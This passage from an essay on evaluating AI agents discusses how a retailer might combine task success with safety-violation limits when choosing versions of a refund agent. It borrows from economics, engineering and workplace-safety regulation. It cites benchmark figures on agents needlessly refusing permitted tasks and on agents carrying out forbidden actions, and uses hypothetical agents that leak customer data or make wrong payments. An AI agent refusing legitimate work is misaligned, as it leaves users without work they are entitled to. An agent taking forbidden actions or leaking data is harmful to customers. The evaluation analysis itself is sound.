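Running each task several times and giving credit only if every run is clean makes the rule stricter, but brings it no closer to being a limit. Levy and colleagues counted a task if any one of three attempts succeeded. When they required all three to succeed and comply, AgentWorkflowMemory's score fell from 20% to 5%. But a stricter rule can leave the ranking unchanged. If runs are independent and tasks are equally hard, B would be clean three times in a row on at most 47% of tasks and C on at least 59%, so C would still score higher.

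The score also depends on the number of rules. In the same tests, clean completion was 18.2% on tasks with one policy and 7.1% on those with more than five, while plain completion hardly changed. If the retailer adds a rule, the score may drop even though the agent is the same, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

A team could also discard runs with a violation instead of counting them as failures, but this can raise a version's score because it removes those runs from the denominator of the success rate as well as the numerator. If C's 200 violations all occurred in runs that failed, discarding them would raise its success rate from 86% to 87.8%.

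### Safety first, success second

Under a *lexicographic* rule, the team ranks versions by violation rate and compares success only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. A comes first with 0.1%, followed by B, C and D. No gain in success can make up for a higher violation rate, and the team doesn't have to retune anything when it adds new versions.

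This gives the same result as an extremely large weight on safety, with the same drawback. A beats B even though both meet the limit, and an agent that refuses every request would beat them both.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on matched tasks, which are variants of a workflow that use the same tools. In one variant, the task looks risky but the agent has permission to do it, so an agent that refuses whatever sounds dangerous does badly. In another, the task looks routine but finishing it would require a forbidden action, so an agent does badly if it goes ahead with whatever sounds harmless.

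| Model | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks | Completes risky-looking permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

A lexicographic rule, which compares safety first, picks Claude Opus 4.8 over Kimi K3. Across the study's 1,000 matched families of tasks, Opus's advantage of about 4 fewer unsafe runs outweighs Kimi's advantage of about 183 more completed tasks. A limit of 0.5% unsafe runs would admit both models and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 would then win on completed tasks. The limit would exclude the uncensored Qwen model, which completes the most permitted tasks but behaves unsafely in a third of the forbidden ones.

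The difference of 4 runs may not be real. An automatic judge rated each run for risk on a scale from 0 to 3, and its ratings were within one point of a human's in 96.7% of comparisons. That is good agreement for most purposes, but a few misjudged runs would be enough to reverse the order of two models at 99.9% and 99.5%, and under a lexicographic rule such errors can determine the whole ranking.

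Ranking versions by safety first also makes the result depend on the choice of test. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), no more than chance would produce. The benchmarks cover different risks, so they need not agree, but a team using this method may get a different winner from each one. A gate also depends on the choice of test, though a version that is well under the limit on every test passes whichever one the team uses.

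Ignoring small differences in safety to repair the ranking can make it circular. Suppose the retailer treats violation rates as equal if they differ by no more than 0.3 percentage points, and someone submits a version F with 82% success and a violation rate of 0.7%. B and A count as equal on safety, so B beats A on success. F and B also count as equal on safety, so F beats B on success. But A beats F on safety because its violation rate is 0.6 points lower. Each version loses to another, so the winner depends on which pair the team compares last.

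Fixed bands avoid the circle. If every rate up to 0.5% falls into the top band, A and B tie on safety and B wins on success. The top band is then a gate. Lower bands, say from 0.5% to 1% and from 1% to 3%, rank the versions that fail, so developers can see which is closest to release.

Strict priority works better for rules that an agent either obeys or breaks than for violation rates. Levy and colleagues rank the organisation's policies above the user's preferences, and those above the instructions for the task at hand. If the organisation requires new code repositories to be private and a user asks for a public one, the agent has to keep it private. Most of the time the three levels don't conflict, and the agent does what the user wants. When a team ranks versions of an agent by violation rate first, the rates are seldom exactly equal, so success hardly ever affects the ranking.

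### Reporting safety on its own

The remaining approach is not to combine safety with anything. Rabanser and colleagues measure four aspects of an agent's reliability and average only three of them:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and robustness is whether it copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Safety gets a score of its own, because they regard violations as "a *tail phenomenon*", which an average would hide:

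safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Each violation has a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1.0 (high). If a task contains several violations, only the worst one counts. The formula follows a long engineering tradition of defining risk as the probability of a failure times its consequences.

When safety is kept out of the overall average, high consistency can't offset a data leak. But within the safety score, lower severity can still offset higher frequency. If 1% of tasks contain a violation of severity 1.0, the score is 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. If 4% contain a violation of severity 0.25, the score is also 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. In 10,000 refund requests, leaking 100 customers' data therefore counts the same as 400 minor lapses. Multiplying frequency by severity can hide a rare catastrophe, so the objection to averaging safety with other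 measures applies here too.

Rabanser and colleagues also publish the score's two components, which distinguish the two agents. The agent with the severe violations scores 0.99 for compliance and 0 for harm severity, where higher is better. The other scores 0.96 and 0.75. A team that wants a limit should therefore apply it to the components. For the refund agent, this could mean one limit for severe violations and a looser one for all violations together. A limit on the combined score could admit a version that the retailer would want to reject. If all of C's violations were minor and all of B's were severe, C would score 0.995 and B 0.996, so any limit that B cleared by at least 0.001 would also admit C, despite its violation rate of 2%.

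Even with good components, a separate column for safety only lets the team discard any version that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *Assessing Sovereignty in Multi-Agent Collaborations* recommends comparisons of this kind for groups of agents, combined with constraints, because single scores hide differences in behaviour. For the refund agent, however, each more successful version also has more violations, so none dominates another and the leader again has to choose among all four. Adding columns for cost and speed usually makes domination even rarer.

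Separate reporting becomes a decision rule once the team sets a limit for the safety column. Yang and colleagues want an agent to complete as many authorised tasks as possible while keeping its rate of unsafe actions at or below a chosen value. They also report needless refusals separately, to help explain why an agent fails to complete permitted tasks, and do not treat them as a second reward to trade against success. Rabanser and colleagues call safety a hard constraint and suggest that an organisation could require a minimum level of safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production. They don't propose a number, but they note that aviation has a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

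### Which rules forbid the trade

In the table below, a rule forbids trading if a version that exceeds the 0.5% limit, however high its task success, can never rank above one that meets the limit.

| Rule | Best of A to C | Best once D arrives | Cost of one more violation | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, then rank by success | B | B | Nothing up to the limit, exclusion above it | Forbids it above the limit |
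| Multiply by a pass-or-fail factor for the whole version | B | B | Nothing up to the limit, a score of zero above it | Forbids it above the limit |
| Multiply by 1 − violation rate | C | D | Slightly less than one completed task | Only makes it dearer |
| Give no credit for a run with a violation, then average | C | D | One completed task at most | Only makes it dearer |
| Rank by violation rate, then success | A | A | More than any gain in success | Forbids it everywhere, even below the limit |
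| Report safety separately, without a limit | None | None | Whatever the reader decides | Leaves it to the reader |
| Report safety separately, with a limit | B | B | Nothing up to the limit, exclusion above it | Forbids it above the limit |

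## How a fixed limit lets many people decide locally

With a gate and a published exchange rate, the retailer can write its policy for the refund agent in one line: the violation rate must be at most 0.5%, and a point of success is worth 1 cent per task. Anyone who works on the agent can test a change, compare the results with that line, and accept or reject the change without asking the leader.

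A point is one percentage point of task success, or one more completed refund in every 100 tasks. One cent on each of those 100 tasks comes to $1, so the retailer is valuing a completed refund at $1. For a version that passes the gate,

value of a change per task = rise in success in points × 1 cent − rise in cost per task

The team accepts the change if this value is positive. Suppose three colleagues each propose a change to version B, which completes 78% of its tasks with a violation rate of 0.4%. The changes are invented, like the rest of the example.

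| Change to B | Task success | Cost per task | Violation rate | Value per task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the order before replying | 81% | 2 cents more | 0.4% | 3 − 2 = 1 cent | Accept |
| Use a cheaper model | 75% | 2 cents less | 0.4% | 2 − 3 = −1 cent | Reject |
| Skip a question that confirms the customer's identity | 84% | Same | 0.7% | Not calculated | Reject |

In 10,000 tasks, the first change completes 300 more refunds, worth $300, and costs $200. The second saves $200 and loses refunds worth $300.

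The third change fails the gate, though it would otherwise be worth 6 cents per task, more than the other two. It completes 600 more refunds per 10,000 tasks with 30 more violations, or 20 refunds for each extra violation. The retailer would have adopted it under the weighted score with w at 0.9, where a violation cancels out nine completed tasks. With the limit, the colleague who proposed it can't get it adopted by persuading anyone, but she knows she has to reduce the violations. She might keep the question for orders above $50 and skip it for the rest. If that version completes 82% of tasks at the same cost, with a violation rate of 0.45%, it passes the gate and is worth 4 cents per task. She can test this and adopt the change on her own.

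The same method works with more tradeable terms, as long as the retailer prices all of them in one unit. Five terms form ten pairs, and a team that set an exchange rate for each pair separately would probably end up with inconsistent rates. If one of the five terms is cost in cents, the retailer needs to set only four prices, and anyone can calculate the other rates from them.

### One exchange rate for everybody

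Agreeing on one price for a point of success matters more than what that price is. Suppose one colleague pays 3 cents more per task to gain a point because she wants more refunds completed. Another gives up a point to save half a cent per task because he wants a lower bill. Each decision looks reasonable alone. Together, they leave the agent completing as many refunds as before but costing 2.5 cents more per task, or $2,500 a month at 100,000 tasks.

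People's intuitions about such prices differ widely. Reinertsen, a product development consultant, described a test in the trade magazine *Machine Design*. Each member of a project team estimates how much more profit the company would make if the product came out three months earlier. On a typical project the highest answer is about 50 times the lowest, and in 15 years he never found a team whose answers differed by less than a factor of ten. As a result, one person may pay $100,000 to save a month while another refuses to spend $2,000 to save a month. These figures come from his own practice, and he sells advice on the problem, but a team can repeat the test in a few minutes.

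His remedy is a short list of prices, which he calls tactical decision rules. The team projects the profit over the product's life, then recalculates it with one change at a time, such as a six-month delay, a 10% rise in unit cost, a 10% shortfall in revenue or a 50% overrun in development expense. Dividing each loss of profit by the size of the change gives a price. In one of his examples, an extra 1% of revenue is worth $100,000 and a month of delay costs $500,000. A feature that adds 5% to revenue but takes three more months would gain $500,000 and lose $1.5 million, so an engineer can reject it without a meeting.

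The retailer could derive its 1-cent figure the same way. If every refund the agent fails to complete goes to an employee, and the employee's time costs $1 per case, a point of success saves 1 cent per task. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Reinertsen points out that inputs such as sales forecasts can easily be 20% off, so calculating to four digits is pointless. If a point were worth 0.8 or 1.2 cents, the team would still accept the first change and reject the second. Both decisions would reverse only if the value fell below two thirds of a cent.

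One team that Reinertsen describes printed its rules on wallet cards, and he suggests updating them quarterly. He also wants the finance department involved from the start, because the company's president will ask the controller whether a month of delay really costs $500,000. Managers have to follow the rules too, because in his experience subordinates go back to intuition if their managers do.

A shared trade-off rate makes a team's decisions consistent, but they could be consistently wrong. Psychology offers some evidence on how accurate rules are. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those made by a formula or statistical rule from the same kind of information. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average, but it was substantially better in only 33%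 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

These were predictions, and the outcome later showed which method was closer. The result is therefore relevant when a leader uses several test measures to predict whether a version will keep customers over the next year. It doesn't help decide how many completed refunds should make up for a leak of customer data, because no later event can show that an answer was right.

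A well-known engineering precedent for a published price comes from the Boeing 777, developed in the early 1990s. *The Principles of Product Development Flow* (Reinertsen, 2009) uses it as an example of decentralised control. Engineers could add up to $300 to the unit cost of the aircraft for each pound of weight they saved. An engineer could therefore add $750 to make a bracket three pounds lighter, but not $700 to save two pounds.

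Kern (2010), in *Airplanes to Application Development*, describes the problem the rule addressed. Boeing gave its 240 design teams, each of up to 40 people, weight and cost goals at the outset. The goals were hard to set accurately, since all the systems depended on one another. A team that was over its weight goal might spend a great deal to remove the last few pounds while another team could have saved the same weight cheaply. With a common price, teams save weight wherever it costs least. Kern says 5,000 engineers could then make such decisions. Design News (1996) counted some 4,200 Boeing engineers at 13 sites at the programme's peak, so sending each trade-off to a chief engineer would have been impractical. Kern's account is second-hand, though, and gives no figure for what the rule saved.

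The $300 is a price, and the engineers used it within requirements they could not relax to save money or weight. The 777 needed its airworthiness certificates no matter how light or cheap it was, and it received them in April 1995.

### Why safety gets a limit and not a price

A price, like a weight in a score, sets no level for violations, even if it was enough to delegate trade-offs between weight and cost. The retailer could publish that one violation counts as much as ten completed refunds, and its staff would decide just as quickly. But if a dozen people each found a change worthwhile on those terms, the violation rate would rise by the combined effect of their changes.

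Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) studies this choice between fixing a price and fixing an amount. It considers a large organisation, possibly a whole economy, that wants to regulate one good, such as clean air. Producing an amount q costs C(q) and yields benefits B(q). If the planners know both curves, the two methods work equally well. They can order the best amount, or set the price at which a profit-maximising producer will choose it.

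The methods differ when the planners are unsure of the costs. If they order an amount, they get it, even if the last unit turns out to cost far more than it is worth. If they name a price, the producer makes less when costs are high and more when they are low, and the planners have to accept the resulting amount. Weitzman calculates the expected advantage of the price over the quantity as

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

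Here σ² is the variance of the planners' error about marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. As the amount grows, marginal cost rises at rate C″ and marginal benefit changes at rate B″, which is negative because each further unit is worth less than the one before. The first term is the loss from letting the amount vary, and the second is the saving from letting the producer respond to true costs. The quantity is the better instrument when Δ is negative, which happens exactly when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises.

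For an agent, the good is the prevention of violations. Suppose the retailer thinks that 40 violations in 10,000 requests is the best level, given what prevention costs. Each further violation costs $2 more to prevent than the last, and the retailer's estimate of that cost is typically off by $20. If the staff face a price per violation, they prevent 10 fewer violations when prevention costs $20 more than expected, which leaves 50, and 10 more when it costs $20 less, which leaves 30. This flexibility saves 20² / (2 × 2) = $100 on average.

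Letting the number of violations vary also does harm. If each further violation does $6 more damage than the last, going from 40 to 50 does more damage than going from 40 to 30 avoids. The average loss is 6 × 10² / 2 = $300, compared with a $100 gain from using a price, so fixing the number is better by $200. If each further violation does only 50 cents more damage than the last, the loss is $25 and the price is better by $75. The more steeply harm rises, the stronger the case for fixing the number.

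One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. A planner who only offers a price for flights can't be sure how many planes will turn up, and too few would be a disaster. Another is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a particular level of pollution. Weitzman adds that setting a price can be disastrous in more circumstances than setting a quantity, so planners who don't know the shapes of the cost and benefit curves may prefer to set a quantity as the more cautious option.

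By this criterion, the case for a limit is weaker for forbidden payments than for data leaks. The retailer loses about the same amount on the hundredth wrong payment as on the first, so it could reasonably set a fixed penalty for each one. With leaks, the damage from each additional one is more likely to grow, because a regulator or newspaper may ignore one leak but investigate fifty. A company might also forbid leaks because it has promised customers privacy or the law requires it. These reasons don't depend on the slope of any curve, and Weitzman deliberately leaves them out of his formula.

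The formula doesn't include uncertainty about benefits, so not knowing how much damage a leak does gives the retailer no reason by itself to favour either method. That uncertainty does matter if it is linked to uncertainty about costs. If prevention tends to be unusually expensive when it is also unusually valuable, the case for a quantity gets stronger, because a price would lead people to cut back on prevention when it matters most. A new kind of fraud could have this effect on a refund agent by making violations both harder to prevent and more damaging.

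Weitzman's model compares a price with an exact amount, whereas the retailer's limit, a violation rate of at most 0.5%, leaves people free to do better. A price could therefore be added for violations below the limit. Weitzman recognises that mixed schemes such as a two-tier price could outperform either simple scheme, but sets them aside because simple instructions are easier to understand.

He also offers evidence against relying too heavily on internal prices. In 1974, companies almost never allocated their own resources by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors had tried this on a limited scale about a decade earlier, and both went back to ordinary planning. Boeing's rule was less ambitious, since nobody earned a profit at $300 a pound and designers used the price only to judge what a pound was worth. The refund team would use its 1 cent figure in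 the same way.

### Limits shared by many teams

Web companies have used shared limits for years, mainly because they run more tests than any leader could judge. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, reported that the search engine had more than 250 experiments running on a typical day. One tested *site links*, which let an advertiser add links to several parts of its website below an ad. The change had to raise average revenue per user without degrading the main measures of user engagement.

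The first version raised revenue but made the engagement measures worse, probably because the longer ads took up more of the page. Bing then showed fewer ads per search, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no significant effect on users. The constraint ruled out the first version, and the people who knew the feature looked for another way to get most of the gain, much as the colleague did when restoring the identity question for large orders.

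*A/B Testing at Scale*, Dmitriev's later Microsoft slides on the same test, states the constraint as a fixed amount of space. Ads could take up the same average height on the page as before, which meant about three ads with site links instead of four without. A designer can check an ad's height before any user sees it, but a drop in engagement shows up only in a test. However, users care about the whole page, so a height limit protects them only to the extent that height is what annoys them. A team that limits the number of payments an agent makes, as a substitute for limiting wrong payments, would have the same problem.

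Bing also automated part of the response, so neither alerts nor shutdowns need a manager's decision. Kohavi describes a system that emails the owner of a badly performing experiment and shuts down experiments with more severe effects on important metrics.

At Spotify, the shared limits are the guardrail metrics that Schultzberg and colleagues describe. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile app's home screen in 2025, or ten new experiments a week. The company defines the required guardrails for the whole screen, so a team cannot leave them out by accident. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, adds that some guardrails, such as app stability, apply to every experiment on the platform, while others are specific to the feature being tested. He advises teams to define guardrails before the experiment,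 because people who wait for the results can explain away any decline.

The 42% is hard to interpret because Rydberg describes it in two ways. He first calls it the share of experiments that Spotify rolls back after guardrail metrics detect a decline, and later the share of ideas that either failed to improve their target or made something else worse. The company's other page also includes experiments with no improvement in the success metric. A feature with no effect would count under the second definition but not the first, so the figure doesn't show how often the guardrails themselves stop a change. Both pages also promote the testing software that Spotify sells.

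Spotify's guardrails are weaker than a fixed constraint. If a guardrail metric declines, the team decides what to do, and it may still release the change if the gain seems large enough. Rydberg writes that guardrails "don't automate the decision". Leaving the decision to the team is useful when a metric is only a rough indicator of what users value. But each of the 58 teams must then judge how much decline is acceptable, and they may judge differently. The retailer's equivalent would be to measure violations in every test and let each colleague decide whether 0.7% was too high.

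Amazon instead gave each team its own number. Crawford, in *Amazon's "two-pizza teams"*, describes small teams of six to ten people, each with a *fitness function*, a single key business metric that the team's leader agreed with senior executives. After that one discussion, the team could decide for itself how to improve the metric. This settles trade-offs within a team better than trade-offs between teams. If one team's metric rewards fast delivery and another's rewards low costs, neither team can tell from its metric how much the company would spend to deliver faster.

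Bryar and Carr, two former Amazon executives, later concluded that a team's size predicted its success less well than whether its leader had the right skills, authority and experience. Published rules don't remove the need for such people, because someone still has to think of a change worth testing, and whoever tests it must have the authority to release it. Delegation can also erode as a company grows. *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how teams that once handled a problem from start to finish come to need several other teams to agree before they write any code.

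These cases come from aircraft design, web search, music streaming and online retail. None compares teams with published limits and prices to similar teams without them, so the cases are better evidence that people can work this way than that doing so improves their decisions.

### When many changes draw on the same limit

An exchange rate can be the same for everyone, but a limit on violations can't simply be copied to every team. Suppose the refund agent consists of ten components, each with its own owner. One looks up orders, another checks identity, another issues payments, and so on. The company tells every owner to keep violations to 0.5% of runs, and every owner does. If the violations occur independently, the share of runs with at least one is

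1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ = 4.9%

In 10,000 requests, that is about 490 runs with a violation, where the retailer meant to allow 50. Nobody has broken a rule. To keep the whole agent at 0.5%, each component may have a violation rate of only

1 − (1 − 0.005)^(1/10) ≈ 0.05%

or about one run in 2,000.

| Components | Whole agent, if each is at 0.5% | Rate for each that keeps the whole at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
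| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 30 | 14.0% | 0.017% |

The second calculation hardly depends on whether the components' violations are independent. The total rate is the sum of the components' rates if their violations never occur in the same run, and lower if some do. Ten components at 0.05% each therefore cannot exceed 0.5% in total. Testing is harder, however, because an owner needs far more runs to confirm a rate of 0.05% than one of 0.5%.

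Dividing the allowance equally among components rarely makes sense. A component that adjusts the tone of a reply can do little damage and needs almost no allowance, while one that issues payments may need most of it. The right share also depends on how often a component runs. A component that runs in one request out of five can commit a violation in 0.25% of those requests and add only 0.05% to the total violation rate.

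Adding up the shares also assumes that a single component causes each violation. One component might correctly retrieve a customer's address, and another might correctly write a helpful reply, but together they could send the address to someone who had not proved their identity. Neither owner would report a violation. The company therefore also has to test the assembled agent against the 0.5% limit, and can only provisionally accept a component that meets its share.

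Changes to a single version raise the same problem. B has 40 violations in 10,000 runs, so it has room for ten more. Suppose two colleagues each test a change that adds eight. Either change alone brings the total to 48, which passes the gate. If the effects add up, both changes together bring it to 56, which is over the limit even though each colleague followed the rule. Rydberg warns of the same pattern at Spotify, where many small declines in a metric nobody is watching can add up to a worse product.

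The team can avoid this by testing each change on top of those it has already accepted. But then the first colleague's change uses up most of the room under the limit, and the second colleague's is rejected. If the first change is worth 1 cent per task and the second is worth 4, the retailer loses 3 cents per task because of the order in which they finished. Reserving a share of the room for each person removes the advantage of finishing first, but in a team of twelve each share would be less than one violation in 10,000 runs. Boeing had similar trouble with its weight goals, since a planner who hands out shares in advance doesn't know who will need them.

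A price on violations would direct the allowance to the most valuable changes, and Weitzman's result for several producers suggests when that is safe. In the earlier case, harm rises by $6 with each violation. If ten teams share the work of prevention and the errors in their cost estimates are unrelated, each team's number of violations moves by about one. Many of these movements cancel, so the total is typically off by about 3 violations instead of 10. The loss from variation falls from $300 to $30 while the saving from flexibility stays at $100, so the price is now better than a fixed limit by $70.

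If all ten estimates are wrong in the same direction, the teams behave like a single team, and the limit is better by $200 as before. The limit and a price do equally well when the correlation between the teams' costs is about 0.26. Weitzman expects a correlation close to 1 among producers that use similar technology, and components built on the same language model fit that description. If a new model is easier to persuade to pay out, prevention gets harder for every owner at the same time. A price alone would then allow violations to rise across the whole agent.

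The retailer can keep the total fixed and let people exchange shares, much as companies trade permits under an emissions cap. Suppose the first colleague has already used eight of the ten spare violations, and the second has a change worth 4 cents per task that needs eight. The owner of the payments component could add a check that prevents eight violations at a cost of 1 cent per task, and pass that allowance on. The team gains 3 cents per task and the total stays at 48. Both of them can work this out from the published rate without the leader. This only works if the team keeps a current record of who is using how much and the final test covers the whole agent.

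Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use a shared allowance of this kind, called an *error budget*. If a service's target is to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, the budget is the other 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. While budget remains, developers can release changes at their own pace. Once they have used it up, they can release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. Developers and reliability engineers no longer have to argue over whether a particular release is too risky, because they can check whether any budget remains.

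An error budget counts failures among real users after a release, while a gate uses tests run beforehand. Using both helps because customers will ask for things the tests did not include. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month, the retailer could set a budget of 50 violations, then stop changing the agent or withdraw the latest version when the budget runs out.

The comparison also fits less well when a failure can't be undone, as when an address leaks. Engineers treat an unused error budget as room to release faster, which is sensible when a failure means that a page doesn't load and the user tries again. But if the retailer ends the month with 30 of its 50 allowed violations unused, it has no reason to want 30 more.

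## What the owner of the limit must still decide

With a published limit and exchange rate, the dozen people who work on the refund agent can decide trade-offs between cost, speed and task success among themselves. They can't set the limit this way, because each of them would gain by loosening it for their own change. The *owner of the limit* is the person or body entitled to set it, change it and grant exceptions. At the retailer, this might be one executive, a committee or the board. The owner makes far fewer decisions than a leader who rules on every version, but each decision applies to all later versions.

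### What the limit counts

The owner of a 0.5% limit on violations must decide whether blocked attempts count. Suppose the agent tries to email a customer's address to a stranger, and a filter stops the message. The retailer should count the attempt if it wants to measure how the agent itself behaves, whereas the rate without blocked attempts shows what happens to customers while the filter stays in place. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, measured the model with the usual classifiers switched off. If version B made 30 blocked attempts in 10,000 runs on top of its 40 violations, its rate would be 0.7% with the blocked attempts and 0.4% without them, so the owner's choice would determine whether it met the limit.

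A separate limit for severe violations can change which versions pass. If the owner allowed leaks in at most 5 of every 10,000 runs, and 10 of B's 40 violations were leaks, B would pass the general limit and fail the leak limit. Each extra limit requires more testing, so the owner can't have one for every kind of harm.

The choice of runs can matter as much as the number of runs. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 requests come from people trying to get money the retailer doesn't owe them, and 36 of B's 40 violations happen on those requests. B's violation rate is then 1.8% on those requests and 0.05% on the rest. If such requests grow from 20% to 40% of the total, B's overall rate rises to about 0.75%, which is over the limit, even though the agent hasn't changed.

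A team can also lower the rate by adding easy requests to the test. If the team tested version C on 30,000 extra questions about opening hours, which give it no opportunity to pay or leak anything, its rate would fall from 2% to 0.5%. The owner can prevent this by specifying the mix of requests, or by setting a limit for the difficult requests alone.

A limit on the violation rate doesn't cap the total number of violations. A 0.5% limit allows 50 violations at 10,000 requests a month and 500 at 100,000. That may be acceptable if the aim is to give each customer the same protection. If the retailer fears what a regulator would do about several hundred leaks, the owner also needs to limit the total.

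### The price inside the limit

Decision analysts, who study choices between options that are better in some respects and worse in others, object to hard cut-offs. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) calls an exchange rate between two objectives a *value trade-off*, and thinks a good decision requires rates that express the decision maker's values. Every limit implies such a rate, so an owner who thinks a cut-off has removed the trade-off between safety and success is still making that trade-off, but without examining the rate.

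With the refund agent, a retailer that chooses B over C gives up 8 completed refunds in every 100 tasks to avoid 1.6 violations, or 5 refunds per violation avoided. At $1 per completed refund, avoiding each violation costs $5.

The price per violation that the same limit implies depends on which other versions are available. It is about $8 against D and nearly $29 against the hypothetical version E. A colleague who picks B over A on success alone accepts extra violations in return for less than $27 each. No single price justifies both refusing E and preferring B to A, which is why no weighted score could put B first. A decision analyst would say this inconsistency counts against the limit, at least if the retailer values every violation the same.

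Economists have a name for what a limit costs at the margin. The *shadow price* is the score a team would gain by loosening the limit slightly. If S(L) is the highest task success available with a violation rate of at most L, then for a small change in L,

shadow price = change in S(L) / change in L

When both rates are shares of the same runs, this is roughly the number of extra completed refunds for each extra violation the owner allows. The colleague who experimented with the identity question has already produced figures for an example, expressed per 10,000 requests.

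| When the agent asks customers to confirm their identity | Completed refunds | Violations | Refunds gained per extra violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (version B) | 7,800 | 40 | |
| Only for orders above $50 | 8,200 | 45 | 80 |
| Never | 8,400 | 70 | 8 |

If the limit were 0.4%, loosening it to 0.45% would gain 80 refunds for each extra violation, and an owner who learned this might well decide that 0.4% was too strict. Loosening it further to 0.7% would gain only 8 refunds for each extra violation, worth $8 in total. The owner should refuse this second change if the average violation costs the retailer more than $8.

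Loosening the 0.5% limit very slightly gains nothing, because nobody has built a version with a violation rate between 0.45% and 0.7%. A team with a short list of versions therefore has to consider the next version that a looser limit would admit. The retailer can also use the figures to estimate what engineering work is worth. For example, if somebody found a way to drop the identity question without adding violations, the retailer would gain 200 refunds per 10,000 requests.

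The objection is a good reason to do this arithmetic before choosing a limit, but not a reason for the retailer to reopen the trade-off for each version. If a dozen people each test one change a week, they have about 600 occasions a year to argue about it, usually just after seeing a good success rate. Each exception can look harmless, but ten that each add 0.05 percentage points raise the violation rate from 0.5% to 1% without anyone proposing to double it.

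This reply justifies leaving the limit alone between reviews, but not ignoring a version like E. In 10,000 requests, E would complete 2,000 more refunds than B and commit 70 more violations. The owner should have both figures at the next review. If the owner then loosens the limit to allow E, the new limit should apply to everyone's versions, including those that colleagues abandoned for failing the old limit.

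### Two levels instead of one

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, sets a fixed limit and also weighs costs. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE had published a first version in 1988, after a report by Sir Frank Layfield recommended it.

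The scheme has three regions. Above an upper level, a risk is unacceptable. Below a much lower level, it is broadly acceptable. In between, a company may run the risk only if it has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which HSE abbreviates to ALARP. Risktec, a consultancy, lists the levels that hazardous industries generally use for one person's yearly risk of death:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
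|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

According to Risktec, HSE chose the figure of 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups of workers already faced. The retailer could find a starting point in the same way, by checking how often its employees make forbidden payments or leak data when they handle refunds. The owner could then use that rate to justify the limit, though an agent that handles far more requests than any employee may need a stricter one.

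Cost matters between the two levels. The key case, according to HSE, is *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* adds that the phrase "reasonably practicable" lets the regulator set goals for companies instead of prescribing what they do. The people who know the mine can therefore choose the precautions.

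The refund team could copy this arrangement. The owner might keep 0.5% as the intolerable level and set 0.01% as broadly acceptable. For versions between the two, the owner might publish an amount, say $20, that the team should be willing to spend to prevent one violation. A check that costs 1 cent per request and prevents eight violations in 10,000 requests comes to $12.50 per violation prevented, so the team adds it. At 3 cents per request it would come to $37.50, and the team may leave it out. The owner could follow the court's reasoning by setting a higher amount for versions near 0.5% than for those near 0.01%. A version above 0.5% fails however expensive the repair would be.

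Unlike a plain gate, this rewards improvements below the limit. It also allows violations to be traded against other goals again, but only where the total is already low enough for the retailer to tolerate. The obvious misuse is to treat the upper level as a target and stop reducing violations once a version is under it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry widely uses HSE's scheme to set its criteria, and they criticise the results in the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

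### Who may grant an exception

Exceptions are common in Airbnb's system for checking experiments, which was meant to stop a team from improving its own metric while damaging another team's. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* gives an example in which a team stopped showing house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings fell, presumably because some guests learned the rules too late.

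InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes the system based on an account by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara. An experiment goes to review if an important metric falls by more than a set percentage. It also has to run long enough for chance to have little effect on the result. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant decline goes to review, however small. Airbnb can allow a larger decline in experiments that cover fewer users, which would otherwise take too long. The threshold therefore depends partly on how quickly people want an answer.

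Airbnb's guardrail system flagged about 25 experiments a month in 2021. The affected teams and other stakeholders discussed each case on its merits. Airbnb then stopped about 5 of the experiments and let the other 20 or so go ahead, so the guardrail worked as a trigger for review rather than a constraint.

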